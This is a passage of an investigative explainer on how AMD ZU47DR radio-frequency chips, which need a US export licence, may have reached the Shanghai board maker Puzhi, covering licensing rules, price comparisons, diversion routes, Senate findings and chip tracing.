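Puzhi planned to sell the finished boards worldwide through Mouser, so it could have replied that many of the chips might leave China again. BIS also considers whether buyers can freely get comparable goods abroad. A Chinese-made RFSoC could help an applicant on that point, but only if it matched AMD's chip, and there is no good public comparison of the two.

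Freedom Bunker's *Short Seller Comes For AMD's "China Problem"* (2026) quotes William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department undersecretary for export administration, as saying that needing a licence doesn't automatically mean being refused one. He was discussing AMD's server firmware, but the point applies to any licence requirement.

So the prediction is reasonable for Puzhi, but too sweeping if applied to all Chinese customers. BIS could be much stricter in practice than its written policy, since the listed factors leave officials plenty of room to refuse. Checking this would require knowing how many applications to send 3A001.a.14 chips to China BIS has received and how many it has approved, but neither figure appears to be public.

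### Military end users and blacklists

The ZU47DR is in class 3A001, so it needs a licence for China whoever the buyer is. BIS also has a rule on "military end users", but it adds little in this case. It requires a licence when military customers buy less sensitive goods that most Chinese customers can buy without one. The August 2026 list of these goods in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* includes electronic devices in class 3A991, which it describes as "not controlled by 3A001".

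A 14-bit receiver chip that runs at 0.3 GSPS, below the limit in 3A001.a.14, might fall into 3A991 instead. An American company could then normally sell it to a Shanghai maker of laboratory instruments without a licence, but would need one to sell it to a military radar developer.

When BIS decides whether to license a sale of the ZU47DR, one factor it weighs under *Part 742* is whether any party to the sale is a military end user. BIS publishes a Military End-User List of companies it has identified, but a company can be a military end user without being on the list.

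The Entity List is broader, because a company on it needs a licence for anything subject to US export rules, including parts that other Chinese companies can buy freely. BIS also sets a policy for reviewing licence applications for each listing. According to Freedom Bunker, the stated policy for IEIT Systems, the Chinese server maker in the Hunterbrook report on AMD, is to deny them.

Puzhi's status on both lists is unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware discussed the chip's classification in some detail without describing the company as listed, but that is weak evidence that it isn't, since the article didn't say that anyone had checked. If Puzhi is on the Entity List, a licence would be even less likely, and any supplier who knowingly dealt with it would find the sale much harder to explain. Even if it isn't, the supplier needed a licence to send the chips to China.

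Puzhi's ownership could also become important if a suspended BIS rule takes effect. The rule would extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies that aren't named on the list but are majority-owned by firms that are, and BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, AskTraders reports.

### Why a licensed sale remains possible

Someone may have obtained a licence to supply Puzhi without the public knowing, because BIS doesn't publish individual licences. Under the agency's Administrative Order One, the Commerce Department may not disclose information from licence applications without the Commerce Secretary's approval. The secrecy protects applicants, since an application can reveal a company's customers, quantities and plans to its competitors.

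It also makes accusations like Patel's hard to check. In November, for example, Hunterbrook found AMD's firmware in software from the blacklisted IEIT, but did not know whether AMD or anyone else had a licence to supply it. AMD did not answer Hunterbrook's questions about licences.

In Puzhi's case, a licensed sale looks unlikely. If AMD had held a licence for these chips, citing it would have been a far simpler defence than talking about diversion. But another company, such as a foreign equipment maker that applied to re-export its spare chips, might have obtained a licence without AMD knowing.

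The secrecy order restricts the Commerce Department, so a company that held a licence could choose to reveal it. Puzhi could also name its supplier, and reporters could then ask that company. BIS officials can already search the agency's own records for a licence that covers the sale.

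## Does the price gap show that AMD sold the chips cheaply in China?

Patel's claim that AMD was the seller is based on the gap between the $1,000 quote in China and the US prices of $36,000 for a single chip and $4,000 to $5,000 in volume. Puzhi almost certainly paid far less than the list price, but board makers elsewhere do too. AMD itself sells a complete board for about half what a distributor charges for the chip on it. The $1,000 quote also looks more like a clearance price for surplus stock than a manufacturer's offer.

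Patel called the sales "dumping", which in trade law means selling a product abroad for less than the seller charges at home. To show that AMD did this, he would need AMD's own prices in China and the US for the same version of the chip, from about the same time and for orders of about the same size. His post as quoted gives no version, date, quantity or seller for the $1,000 price. The only other public support for that figure is the anonymous reply that put the going rate in China at about $800. Patel is the only source for the US volume price.

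His "1/4" also compares a price for large American orders with one for "crowdfunding campaigns", which need few chips and would normally pay much more for each. If the quote is genuine, the gap is even stranger than Patel suggested, but that strangeness is also a reason to doubt that the quote came from AMD.

### What a single chip costs

AMD makes the ZU47DR in several versions. The full part number of Puzhi's chip is XCZU47DR-2FFVE1156I, where 2 is the speed grade, FFVE1156 is a package with 1,156 contacts, and I stands for an industrial temperature range.

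Distributors publish a separate price for each version. Avnet's *XCZU47DR-1FSVE1156I* and Avnet's *XCZU47DR-1FSVG1517E* cover the slower grade 1, Avnet's *XCZU47DR-L1FFVE1156I* a low-power version, and Avnet's *XCZU47DR-2FSVG1517E* the faster grade 2 in a larger package. DigiKey's *XCZU47DR-2FFVE1156I* and IBS Electronics' *AMD XCZU47DR-2FFVE1156I* are for the exact chip on the P047. Before tax, a single chip cost:

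| Version | Contacts | Seller | Date | Price | In stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 1,156 | Avnet | December 2025 | $18,928 | 15 |
| Grade 1 | 1,517 | Avnet | April 2026 | $17,887 | 0 |
| Low-power | 1,156 | Avnet | May 2026 | $21,200 | 77 |
| Grade 2 | 1,517 | Avnet | April 2026 | $24,327 | 0 |
| Grade 2, as on the P047 | 1,156 | DigiKey | October 2025 | €21,482 | 0 |
| Grade 2, as on the P047 | 1,156 | DigiKey | May 2026 | €26,648 | 0 |
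| Grade 2, as on the P047 | 1,156 | IBS Electronics | June 2026 | $43,975 | Not given |

Patel's $36,000 is believable for Puzhi's version. It lies between the "US$30,000+" DigiKey price cited in the *PZSDR* post and the price at IBS Electronics. It would be far too high for a speed grade 1 chip, which costs about 18 times the Chinese quote rather than 36 times. In April, Avnet charged 36% more for grade 2 than for grade 1 in the same package. The size of the price gap therefore depends on which version the Chinese seller was offering.

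### Why list prices are so high

An engineer building a prototype needs only one or two programmable chips, and their price matters little compared with months of the engineer's salary. A manufacturer that needs thousands can bargain much harder, because it could instead pay for a custom chip that does just one job.

Xilinx's *Form 10-K* (2014), an annual report from before AMD bought the company, explains that a custom chip is smaller and cheaper to produce than a programmable one but has a high fixed development cost. Custom chips have therefore generally been the better choice for high-volume products. Altera, a rival maker of programmable chips, describes the same trade-off in its *Form 10-K* for 2012, along with a strategy of using cheaper products to win larger orders.

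With some invented numbers, suppose that a custom radio chip costs $30 million to develop and $200 each to produce. The cost per chip is then:

cost per chip = $200 + $30 million ÷ number of chips

A customer that needs 100 chips would pay $300,200 for each custom chip, so a programmable chip at $36,000 is much cheaper. Custom chips cost $3,200 each for an order of 10,000 and $500 each for an order of 100,000. A company selling programmable chips therefore has to charge its largest customers a small fraction of the list price to keep them.

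These discounts don't show up on distributors' websites. For one older AMD chip, Avnet cut the unit price from $42.50 to $35.00 for orders of 100, a discount of 18%. IBS Electronics lists the same unit price for 10,000 ZU47DRs as for one, so 10,000 would cost $440 million. Presumably nobody has paid that, because large customers ask for a private quote instead.

Patel's US volume price of $4,000 to $5,000 is therefore plausible, even without a second source, and the $36,000 price is a poor guide to what any board maker pays in China or the US.

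### Boards that cost less than their chips

The prices of finished boards are more informative, because a company doesn't normally sell a board for less than its parts cost.

Some makers mount the ZU47DR on a module, a small board that plugs into a customer's equipment. The distributor Farnell lists Avnet's XRF8 module, and DigiKey lists a module and a development kit from iWave, an Indian company. FPGA Developer's *AXW47* describes a board by the Chinese maker Alinx that uses exactly the same chip as the P047. *AntSDR T510 Pre-launch*, an undated post on RTL-SDR Blog, covers a radio from another Chinese maker, MicroPhase.

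AMD's own ZCU208 and the RFSoC 4x2, a teaching board from the American company Real Digital, are useful for comparison because both use the closely related ZU48DR. FPGA Developer's *List of RFSoC dev boards* includes the RFSoC 4x2.

| Product | Chip | Date | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRF8 module | ZU47DR, grade 1 | July 2025 | $25,995 | Farnell |
| iWave module | ZU47DR, grade 2 | November 2025 | $14,445 | DigiKey |
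| iWave kit | ZU47DR, grade 2 | November 2025 | $16,660 | DigiKey |
| iWave kit | ZU47DR, grade 2 | May 2026 | $19,149 | DigiKey |
| Alinx AXW47 | ZU47DR, grade 2 | August 2026 | £13,318 | FPGA Developer |
| P047 | ZU47DR, grade 2 | July 2026 | $6,699 | Puzhi |
| P047 | ZU47DR, grade 2 | Undated | $8,749 | *PZSDR* |
| AntSDR T510 | ZU47DR, grade not given | Undated | About $5,000 | *AntSDR T510 Pre-launch* |
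| AMD ZCU208 | ZU48DR, grade 2 | Undated | $15,995 | AMD |
| RFSoC 4x2 | ZU48DR, grade 1 | October 2025 | $2,149 (academic) | FPGA Developer |

Avnet's module is the only one that clearly costs more than its chip would on its own, by about $7,000. It was already expensive in 2022, when CNX Software's *XRF16 Gen3 SOM features Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ RFSoC ZU49DR* gave a price of $22,995 for an XRF8.

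iWave's module cost $14,445 at a time when DigiKey was charging more than €21,000 for a bare chip of the same speed grade. Unless iWave was losing money, it was paying well under the distributor's price. AMD's own board is an even clearer case. Avnet's *XCZU48DR-2FFVG1517E* gives $30,833 for a bare ZU48DR of the same speed grade as the one on the ZCU208, so the chip costs nearly twice as much as AMD's complete board.

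The RFSoC 4x2 is even cheaper. Avnet's *XCZU48DR-1FFVE1156E* lists a grade 1 ZU48DR, in a smaller package, at $19,725, about nine times the academic price of the whole board. According to Real Digital's *RFSoC 4x2*, AMD has to approve each academic buyer before sending a discount code. Companies have to ask for a price. AMD presumably supports the academic price because students who learn on its chips may later buy them at work.

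The *PZSDR* post took the P047's price as a sign that AMD favours Asian manufacturers. But an American maker and AMD itself also sell boards for much less than the distributor price of the chips on them, so the gap can exist without a special discount for Asia. Other AMD chips have similar gaps. Communications of the ACM describes a development kit called the VD100 that costs just over a tenth as much as AMD's own VEK280, though AMD's kit has a larger chip.

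The academic discount also slightly supports Patel's argument, because it shows that AMD will sell an RFSoC for a tiny fraction of its list price when it has a reason to.

### What Puzhi could have paid

The P047's price of $6,699 is a rough upper limit on what Puzhi paid for its chip. That price also had to cover memory, clock circuits, two fast optical ports, a metal case, 23 radio cables, assembly, free worldwide shipping and, presumably, Crowd Supply's share.

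Suppose that everything except the chip costs $1,500 a board, and that Puzhi and Crowd Supply together keep a quarter of the price. Both numbers are guesses, but they give an idea of the scale:

money left for the chip = board price × 0.75 − $1,500

That leaves about $3,500 at the $6,699 price and about $5,100 at the $8,749 price. Patel says large American customers pay $4,000 to $5,000, which is between those two figures, so Puzhi could have paid roughly the same and still made a normal profit.

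The July price is also consistent with a $1,000 chip, which would leave Puzhi and Crowd Supply about $4,200 to share, or 63% of that price. That share is large, but a company that expects to sell only a few boards has to recover its design costs from them. Puzhi may also have sold the first boards at a loss to attract attention, in which case even $6,699 would not be a reliable ceiling on the chip's price.

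The AntSDR T510 is better evidence for Patel's claim than the P047. If the radio sells for $5,000, the same guesses leave only $2,250 for the chip, well below his US volume price. MicroPhase could have had lower costs or accepted a thinner margin, and "about US$5000" is a blogger's summary of asking prices on Chinese marketplaces. Still, if customers can buy the radio at that price, some ZU47DRs are probably being sold in China for less than large American buyers pay.

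### Who would sell one for $1,000?

AMD could in principle have cut its prices in China to keep customers, since it now faces competition from a Chinese-made RFSoC. But a general discount in China should have reached other Chinese board makers too. Alinx's AXW47 has the same chip as the P047 and costs about twice as much as the P047 did in July, even if one counts a pound as a dollar. This is only weak evidence against a discount, because Alinx may charge whatever its customers will pay.

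Public prices in China don't show a discount either. In March 2026 the Chinese site of the distributor element14 listed AMD's ZCU208 at 154,294 yuan before tax. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $22,000, well above AMD's US price. The listing doesn't prove that element14 sold any boards in China or could lawfully have done so. The broker ichome, which has a warehouse in Hong Kong or Shenzhen, lists a bare ZU47DR at $26,607 in *XCZU47DR-2FFVG1517I*. AMD could still have offered private discounts, but it would have given up at least $3,000 on each chip compared with a large American order.

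A company that bought chips at the US volume price and resold them for $1,000 would also lose $3,000 or more on each one. Resale explains the P047's price much better than it explains Patel's quote, because a trader could buy chips at $4,000, add a few hundred dollars and still sell at a price Puzhi could afford. Resale would explain the $1,000 quote only if AMD's largest customers pay much less than Patel thinks. That is possible, because a telecoms company ordering 100,000 chips has far more bargaining power than one ordering 1,000.

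The simplest explanation for such a low price is that the chips are surplus. A manufacturer that cancels a product or scraps old equipment has already paid for the chips, so it gains from any price that covers the cost of selling them. Hackaday's *A Xilinx Zynq Linux FPGA Board for Under 20* (2020) describes a precedent, in which the boards came from decommissioned cryptocurrency miners. The ZU47DR reached production in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware, so the first equipment to use it could now be old enough to scrap.

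Surplus would also fit the anonymous claim that the Chinese price fell from $1,000 to $800 within a year. DigiKey's price for new chips rose 24% between October 2025 and May 2026. If AMD were supplying both markets, the two prices should move in the same direction, whereas the price of old stock depends on how much of it traders are trying to sell.

The surplus theory is also incomplete, because nobody has publicly identified a product that contained large numbers of ZU47DRs and ended up as scrap. Examining Puzhi's chips could help, since salvaged ones would tend to have old manufacturing dates and traces of earlier soldering, while chips that AMD had recently sold would be new.

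It is also possible that nobody could have bought a ZU47DR for $1,000. Online prices for such chips can be absurd. *XCZU47DR-1FFVG1517I*, a page from the circuit board company RayMing PCB, advertises the chip at $19, reduced from $20. ChipInStock's *XCZU47DR-2FFVE1156I* claimed in 2024 to have 30,921 of Puzhi's exact chip in stock at $0.00. A broker can quote a low price to attract enquiries, then raise the price or send a fake. But a cheap chip isn't necessarily fake. The hardware analyst azonenberg examined a different Xilinx chip, bought cheaply on AliExpress, and found that it "so far appears legit".

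A false quote would explain only the $1,000 figure, not how Puzhi and MicroPhase can sell whole radios for a fraction of the chip's list price. They must have some cheaper source of chips.

The price is almost no evidence of whether the seller had a licence. BIS could have approved a sale at $1,000 or at $10,000, and a licence would give AMD no reason to charge Puzhi less than it charges a large American customer.

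### Were Americans waiting while China was supplied?

Tom's Hardware contrasted long waits at Western distributors with Puzhi's November shipping date. The difference could suggest that AMD was serving Chinese customers first.

Western distributors did have long waits for some versions of the chip, but not for others. In May 2026, DigiKey quoted a 40-week wait for Puzhi's version, and DigiKey's *XCZU47DR-2FFVG1517I* listed 52 weeks for one in a larger package. That same month, Avnet had 77 low-power ZU47DRs that it could ship within one business day. Buyers who didn't need a bare chip could also get AMD's ZCU208 board. DigiKey's *Zynq UltraScale+ RFSoC ZCU208 V1 XCZU48DR* shows 82 in stock.

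Avnet's pages also give a "factory lead time" of 280 weeks, more than five years, for several versions. This is probably a mistake in the units, since 280 days is 40 weeks, the wait that DigiKey and IBS Electronics quote for Puzhi's version. Avnet's figures of 154 weeks for a grade 1 ZU47DR and 112 and 119 weeks for some older AMD chips are also multiples of seven, which is consistent with the site converting weeks to days but still labeling them as weeks.

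Long waits weren't specific to the RFSoC either. Avnet's *XAZU4EV-1SFVC784Q* lists the same 280-week wait, with 425 chips in stock, for an AMD chip that has no radio converters and much lighter export controls. Avnet's *XCZU5EV-2SFVC784I* lists a 52-week wait for another such chip. The delays may therefore have come more from AMD's production of programmable chips in general than from demand for the RFSoC.

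A lead time is the wait for a new order from the factory, and Puzhi already had working boards by July. Its shipping date depended on how quickly it could finish more boards, and perhaps on chips it had bought months earlier. In October 2025, DigiKey was quoting only 16 weeks for the same version. A Western customer who ordered then could have expected the chips by mid-February 2026, almost four months before Puzhi opened its campaign. Whoever supplied Puzhi could have bought the chips through an ordinary distributor without getting priority over other customers.

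## How could the chips have reached Shanghai, and what could AMD have known?

If AMD's denial is true, at least one other company handled Puzhi's chips before Puzhi did. Nobody has publicly identified that company. Chinese board makers have been designing products around the ZU47DR since at least early 2024, and a promotion that AMD runs with Crowd Supply included the P047. AMD could have noticed the trade well before Patel did, even if it played no part in it.

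### Other boards with the same chip

Alinx, whose AXW47 board uses the same chip as the P047, issued a manual for an earlier board 27 months before Puzhi opened its campaign. The first version of Alinx's *AXRF47 User Manual* (2024) came out on 11 March 2024. It gives the full part number of the chip version on the P047, and the uses it suggests for the board include "early warning/radar". Embedded world's trade-fair listing, *Alinx Electronic Limited*, gives the company's address as Shanghai's Songjiang district. At least one customer seems to have been outside China, since KFUPM, a Saudi university, lists the AXRF47 among its facilities in *AXRF47 dev Board & Kit with AMD Zynq™ US+ RFSoC ZU47DR*.

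Puzhi had also been selling the chip before the P047. By July 2025, an eBay shop was offering a plug-in Puzhi module with a ZU47DR for up to C$5,249.66 (less than US$4,000). In June 2026, MicroPhase was preparing its own Crowd Supply campaign. The company's *AntSDR T510 AI* describes a radio that combines a ZU47DR with a graphics processor to classify signals with AI as they arrive.

Three companies don't usually spend months designing products around a chip unless they expect to keep getting it. A single box of leftover chips could explain Puzhi's first few boards, but probably not all three companies' products. The companies may still have shared one source, such as a broker with a large stock. AMD called Puzhi's case a "recent instance", but by then it had been going on in public for at least two years.

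Alinx calls itself "the official partner of XILINX". It is unclear whether AMD agrees, or whether AMD has a formal relationship with Puzhi or MicroPhase. A partnership would have given AMD a reason to look at the company's catalogue. It would not show where the chips came from, because a company could work with AMD on chips that need no licence and buy its ZU47DRs from somebody else.

None of the three makers was hiding. Puzhi wrote to RTL-SDR Blog to announce its radio, according to the *PZSDR* post, and printed the chip's full name on its campaign page. People who think they are holding smuggled goods don't normally behave that way. Puzhi may have believed its supplier had the right papers, or it may not have expected anyone in China to object.

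The board makers also have some loose connections to Russia. The Russian company Macro Group hosts a product guide by Puzhi (2023) that gives a Macro Group email address for custom orders. Macro Group also hosts a manual for a ZU47DR board from another, unnamed maker, and Alinx's manual is on a Russian site too. These documents suggest that if somebody had applied for a licence to supply the makers, BIS would have had questions about where the boards might go, though they don't prove that anyone sold a ZU47DR in Russia.

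### Routes that investigators have described

Tom's Hardware estimates that Xilinx and AMD have sold the ZU47DR to tens or even hundreds of companies in different countries. The route to Shanghai could have started with any of them.

The simplest route is through a customer who resells the chips. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that the American chip maker Analog Devices reviewed its own sales and found three significant risks: brokers selling to distributors, resale on the open market and resale through other companies' websites. Analog Devices stopped selling to brokers and resellers and set up a team to look for suspicious orders. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 financial year.

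Other routes involve a buyer who intends from the start to send the goods to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes a much larger alleged scheme, in which an intermediary that the indictment calls "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say servers worth more than $510 million went on to China in a few weeks of 2025.

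C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips inside larger equipment contracts. Puzhi is less likely to have used that route because it needed bare chips to solder onto its own boards.

All these cases involve AI hardware. A ZU47DR is only a few centimetres across, so it would be much easier to carry over a border than a server. But smugglers expect to be paid for their risk, so smuggling doesn't easily explain a quote as low as $1,000.

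Surplus stock fits the low price better. AMD's chief compliance officer told the Senate subcommittee that people who divert chips to Russia like FPGAs because they last unusually long and can be reconfigured for a completely different use (Scurry, 2024, *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*). The ZU47DR has both traits, so a chip left over from a cancelled mobile base station would work just as well in Puzhi's radio if it was undamaged.

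Finally, somebody may have had a licence. These routes would leave different traces in AMD's records:

| Route | What AMD's records would probably show |
|---|---|
| A distributor's customer resells its chips | A sale to the distributor and perhaps the customer's name |
| A company in a third country buys for a Chinese client | A sale to that country, with a false or incomplete account of the end use |
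| A broker sells surplus or salvaged chips | An ordinary sale, possibly years earlier |
| Another company ships under its own licence | The original sale, but not necessarily the licence |

AMD's statement that the case is "unrelated to any direct AMD sales or shipments" could be true for every row. But taken literally, it covers more than AMD is likely to have known. If AMD had sold 5,000 chips directly to a telecoms company, which later got rid of 200, and some of those ended up with Puzhi, the case would be related to a direct AMD sale. AMD would have had to trace Puzhi's chips to rule that out, but it could have checked its customer list for Puzhi's name in minutes. AMD probably meant that it didn't sell or ship anything directly to Puzhi.

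### How AMD chips reached Russian weapons

The best-documented case of AMD chips ending up where they shouldn't is their use in Russia's war against Ukraine. It is relevant here because Senate investigators saw what AMD knew about its supply chain.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, researchers have been taking apart Russian missiles and drones to identify their parts. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 450 foreign components and found that 318 were American. AMD, including Xilinx, was among the ten most common makers. According to Army Technology, the sample had grown to nearly 2,500 components by the time of a Senate hearing in September 2024. AMD had made roughly 5% of them, Analog Devices 16% and Texas Instruments 15%.

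The Senate subcommittee began investigating AMD, Intel and those two companies in September 2023, and its Democratic majority published the findings a year later. The companies said that their direct customers were not the main source of the leak. The subcommittee reasoned that, if so, the chips "must come from customers of customers". Most went through firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, and others through countries such as Turkey, Kazakhstan and Armenia.

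The four companies' combined exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, and those to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher. But Scurry testified that AMD accounted for none of the chips in 18 of the 27 figures in the subcommittee's chart, a single chip in two more, and less than 3% in each of the rest. The subcommittee had warned readers not to assume that the increases applied equally to all four companies.

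Its more damaging finding was that AMD had the means to find buyers who might be supplying Russia but didn't use them until BIS asked it to. In early 2024 BIS gave the companies customs data and asked them to compare it with their own sales records, including any they had on their distributors' customers. Each company found such buyers. AMD then ran a special search with commercial risk-analysis software and found 11 more, which it reported to BIS in June 2024. The Kyiv School of Economics had used similar customs data, which AMD could have bought, in a public report a year earlier.

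The subcommittee also called AMD's programme for checking its own export controls the "most lacking" of the four, because AMD had no routine annual audit. AMD explained that it audited in response to specific problems and hadn't found any in its compliance department since the invasion. This argument is rather circular, since an audit is one way to find such problems.

AMD did better with its distributors. Every one of its distributor audits covered export controls, which wasn't true at Intel or Texas Instruments. However, AMD didn't audit every distributor each year. Scurry said AMD's auditors visited a distributor's premises, checked shipping documents against reported sales and asked how the staff screened customers. AMD told the subcommittee that during 2024 it would check who all its distributors were selling to, and Scurry promised an audit of AMD's own export controls in 2025. An investigator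 would want to see both results, because Alinx was already offering its ZU47DR board when AMD made those promises.

Scurry said the problem was hard partly because the chips AMD could trace from the battlefield were typically many years old, and substantial numbers of chips had been in circulation legally before the invasion. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons and their parts, had testified in February 2024 that a growing share of the American chips in Russian weapons dated from after the invasion. Both accounts may be right, since Spleeters was speaking about American chips in general and Scurry about AMD's. Old stock is a weaker explanation for the ZU47DR, because exporting the chip to China has required a licence for as long as it has existed.

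AMD chips are still being diverted. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms* reported that Ukraine had found an AMD FPGA in Russia's upgraded Iskander-1000 ballistic missile.

According to Fortune (2026), the US government relies on companies' compliance programmes as a "cure-all". Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024) quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, as saying that manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia. His claim that they failed "consciously" goes further than his staff's findings about AMD, most of which describe a company that was slow and didn't look hard enough.

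The government also had failings in enforcing export controls. A second report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in December 2024, examined the Commerce Department's enforcement and described "vast, barely disguised smuggling networks" in China.

### The lawsuits in Texas

On 10 December 2025, lawyers for Ukrainian victims filed five lawsuits in Dallas against AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and Mouser Electronics, the distributor that later shipped the P047. Curriden (2025), of the legal news site The Texas Lawbook, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of selling to third parties that they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia. One complaint concerns the July 2024 missile strike on Kyiv's largest children's hospital.

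The cases are now in federal court. *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) describes a May 2026 hearing at which a lawyer for Texas Instruments argued that finding chips in missiles was not enough, and that the plaintiffs had to show that these companies' chips were in the weapons that hurt them and "got there through misconduct". Intel's lawyer added that export control was a federal matter, so a Texas court should not judge it. The plaintiffs answered that export law requires companies to know their customers and watch for warning signs.

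Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the claims on 1 July. *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms* (Curriden, 2026) reports that he rejected the argument that federal law blocked the claims, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries, without which the harm would not have happened. He let them try again (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*).

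They did, and in August the companies asked him to dismiss the new version too, saying it had the same defects (Brewer, *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says*, 2026). At a hearing on 6 November, Fitzwater asked what duty a chip maker had under Texas law to keep its products out of Russian missiles. He was doubtful, according to the headline of Brewer's *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes* (2026). No later ruling had been found by 6 December.

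To win compensation, the plaintiffs in the lawsuits have to connect a company's conduct to a particular explosion. A BIS investigator looking into Puzhi's chips wouldn't have to prove that anyone got hurt. But both would face the same gap in the evidence between a sale that AMD recorded and a chip that turned up somewhere else.

### AMD's name on the campaign

Puzhi's campaign page described the P047 radio as "part of AMD FPGA Playground", a connection that AMD's statement didn't mention.

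Crowd Supply's *AMD FPGA Playground* is a promotion for projects that use AMD's programmable chips, with workshops, livestreams and giveaways. Its list of projects includes a one-line description of the P047 that gives the chip's full name. Project creators apply by telling Crowd Supply they are interested. A project must "uniquely showcase AMD technology" and pass Crowd Supply's usual vetting. Admission is case by case and "solely at the discretion of AMD and Crowd Supply".

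AMD and Crowd Supply were working together at the time. Crowd Supply's *xSDR, Modos Paper Monitor Update, Projects Coming Soon* (2026), an update to the Playground's followers on 31 May, announced AMD as a sponsor of Crowd Supply's annual conference in July. Puzhi launched the P047 ten days after that update.

So AMD's brand was helping to advertise a board made in Shanghai and containing a chip that needs a licence to go there. The campaign page gave both facts, and it carried the Playground label by mid-July, about two months before Patel's post.

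It is less clear who at AMD knew. The rules give AMD a say over admissions, but Crowd Supply may do most of the choosing, with AMD approving a list or stepping in only when it objects. If someone at AMD reviewed the P047, they probably worked in marketing and would have seen an attractive radio built around one of the company's most advanced chips. To see the problem, they would also have needed to know how the US classifies the ZU47DR. AMD's export staff would have known, but nothing public suggests anyone asked them.

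Scurry's testimony makes this harder to excuse. She said that all AMD employees take annual compliance training, that a new Anti-Diversion Committee would help staff across the company recognise signs of diversion, and that every order has to pass an export review. A Playground application isn't an order, so it could have missed that review and still contained better evidence of a possible diversion than most orders do.

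None of this shows that AMD supplied Puzhi's chips. The Playground label counts slightly against the idea that AMD knowingly ran an illegal sales channel, because a company doing that would have little reason to put its own name on the result. It is much easier to imagine that AMD was careless. Its staff may instead have assumed that Puzhi had bought its chips with a licence.

Mouser's role is also less incriminating than it first appears. It would have handled boards leaving China, which doesn't show how the chips got in. Mouser would have its own legal problem if it knowingly handled illegally exported goods, but there is no public evidence that it knew.

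Tom's Hardware published AMD's statement but no comment from Crowd Supply or Mouser. AMD's denial doesn't rule out promotion through the Playground, since promoting a product is neither selling nor shipping it. AMD could have answered more fully by saying who admitted the P047 to the Playground, what they checked and whether AMD had since asked Puzhi where it bought its chips. AMD could have asked through Crowd Supply, which was in contact with Puzhi throughout the campaign.

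### Tracing a chip

An investigator tracing the source of Puzhi's chips would start with the markings on their packages, which normally include the part number, the date of manufacture and a lot code that identifies the batch. Some packages carry these details in a small square barcode. AMD can look up the lot code in its records to see when it shipped the batch and to whom.

AMD has helped trace its chips before, for Conflict Armament Research, which sends "trace requests" to manufacturers when it finds their chips in weapons. In March 2024 AMD answered 16 requests from the previous November, and in early June it answered 7 from late March. Its replies gave the date of manufacture and, where AMD had the information, the shipping date, the distributor and the intended end user. According to the Senate subcommittee, AMD was the only one of the four companies to give useful answers. Intel responded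 to one question about distributors by pointing to the public list on its website, and Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests and answered none by July 2024.

If AMD worked at the same speed on Puzhi's chips, a trace that began in late September 2026 would finish between early December and the end of January. But AMD would first need the markings from one of the chips.

Here is how a trace might go, with invented details. The markings show that the chip is from a lot made in early 2025. AMD's records show it sent 400 chips from that lot to a distributor in May. According to the distributor's sales records, 12 customers received some of them. Eleven can show that the chips are in their products or still in stock. The twelfth, an equipment maker in Malaysia, sold 60 to a broker in Hong Kong, whose invoices show that chips went on to Shanghai.

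AMD may already have part of this trail. Scurry said that AMD collects point-of-sale records, which show who bought its products from a distributor. In the example, AMD could use these records to find the Malaysian company without asking anyone. It couldn't use them to find the Hong Kong broker, because the distributor wasn't involved in that later sale.

Tracing can also fail earlier in the supply chain. Texas Instruments once sold chips through its website to someone who appeared to be supplying Russia. When BIS asked who the end user was, the company had only a box the buyer had ticked to say the chips weren't for the military. Lot codes don't always identify the distributor, because one batch may go to several, and a dishonest seller can replace the markings. Scurry said many of the chips AMD had seen from the battlefield were mismarked or counterfeit, which made some of them impossible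 to trace.

A complete fake is unlikely, because Puzhi's boards apparently work and a chip this complex would be hard to imitate. Relabelling is more plausible. For example, a seller could put new markings on a slower ZU47DR and sell it as a faster one.

AMD's chips of this generation have a second identifier that is harder for a relabeller to alter, a 96-bit serial number called Device DNA. AMD sets it at the factory, and anyone with a working board can read it with software, without removing the chip's cooling. It would be the best evidence if AMD had recorded which serial numbers went into which shipment, but it is unclear whether AMD does this.

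Getting hold of a chip shouldn't be difficult. If Puzhi sends its boards to Mouser as planned, US officials could examine them at the distributor's warehouse. AMD could also order an Alinx board or ask the Saudi university for the details of the one it owns, although either would trace Alinx's supply, which may differ from Puzhi's.

Even the date of manufacture would help. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips from March 2026, so they went from the factory to the drone in about eight months at most. A similarly recent date on one of Puzhi's chips would leave AMD with only a few months of sales to check. An old date would be less useful, because a chip from 2021 could have spent five years in a warehouse or a base station, or been in Shanghai the whole time.

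## Could selling chips to China be treason?

Even if investigators traced Puzhi's chips back to an AMD sales office, they would not have a case of treason. Helping another country is treason only if that country is an "enemy", and most legal scholars who have written on the question think this requires open hostilities with the United States. There were none with China in 2026. A knowing, unlicensed sale could still be a serious export crime.

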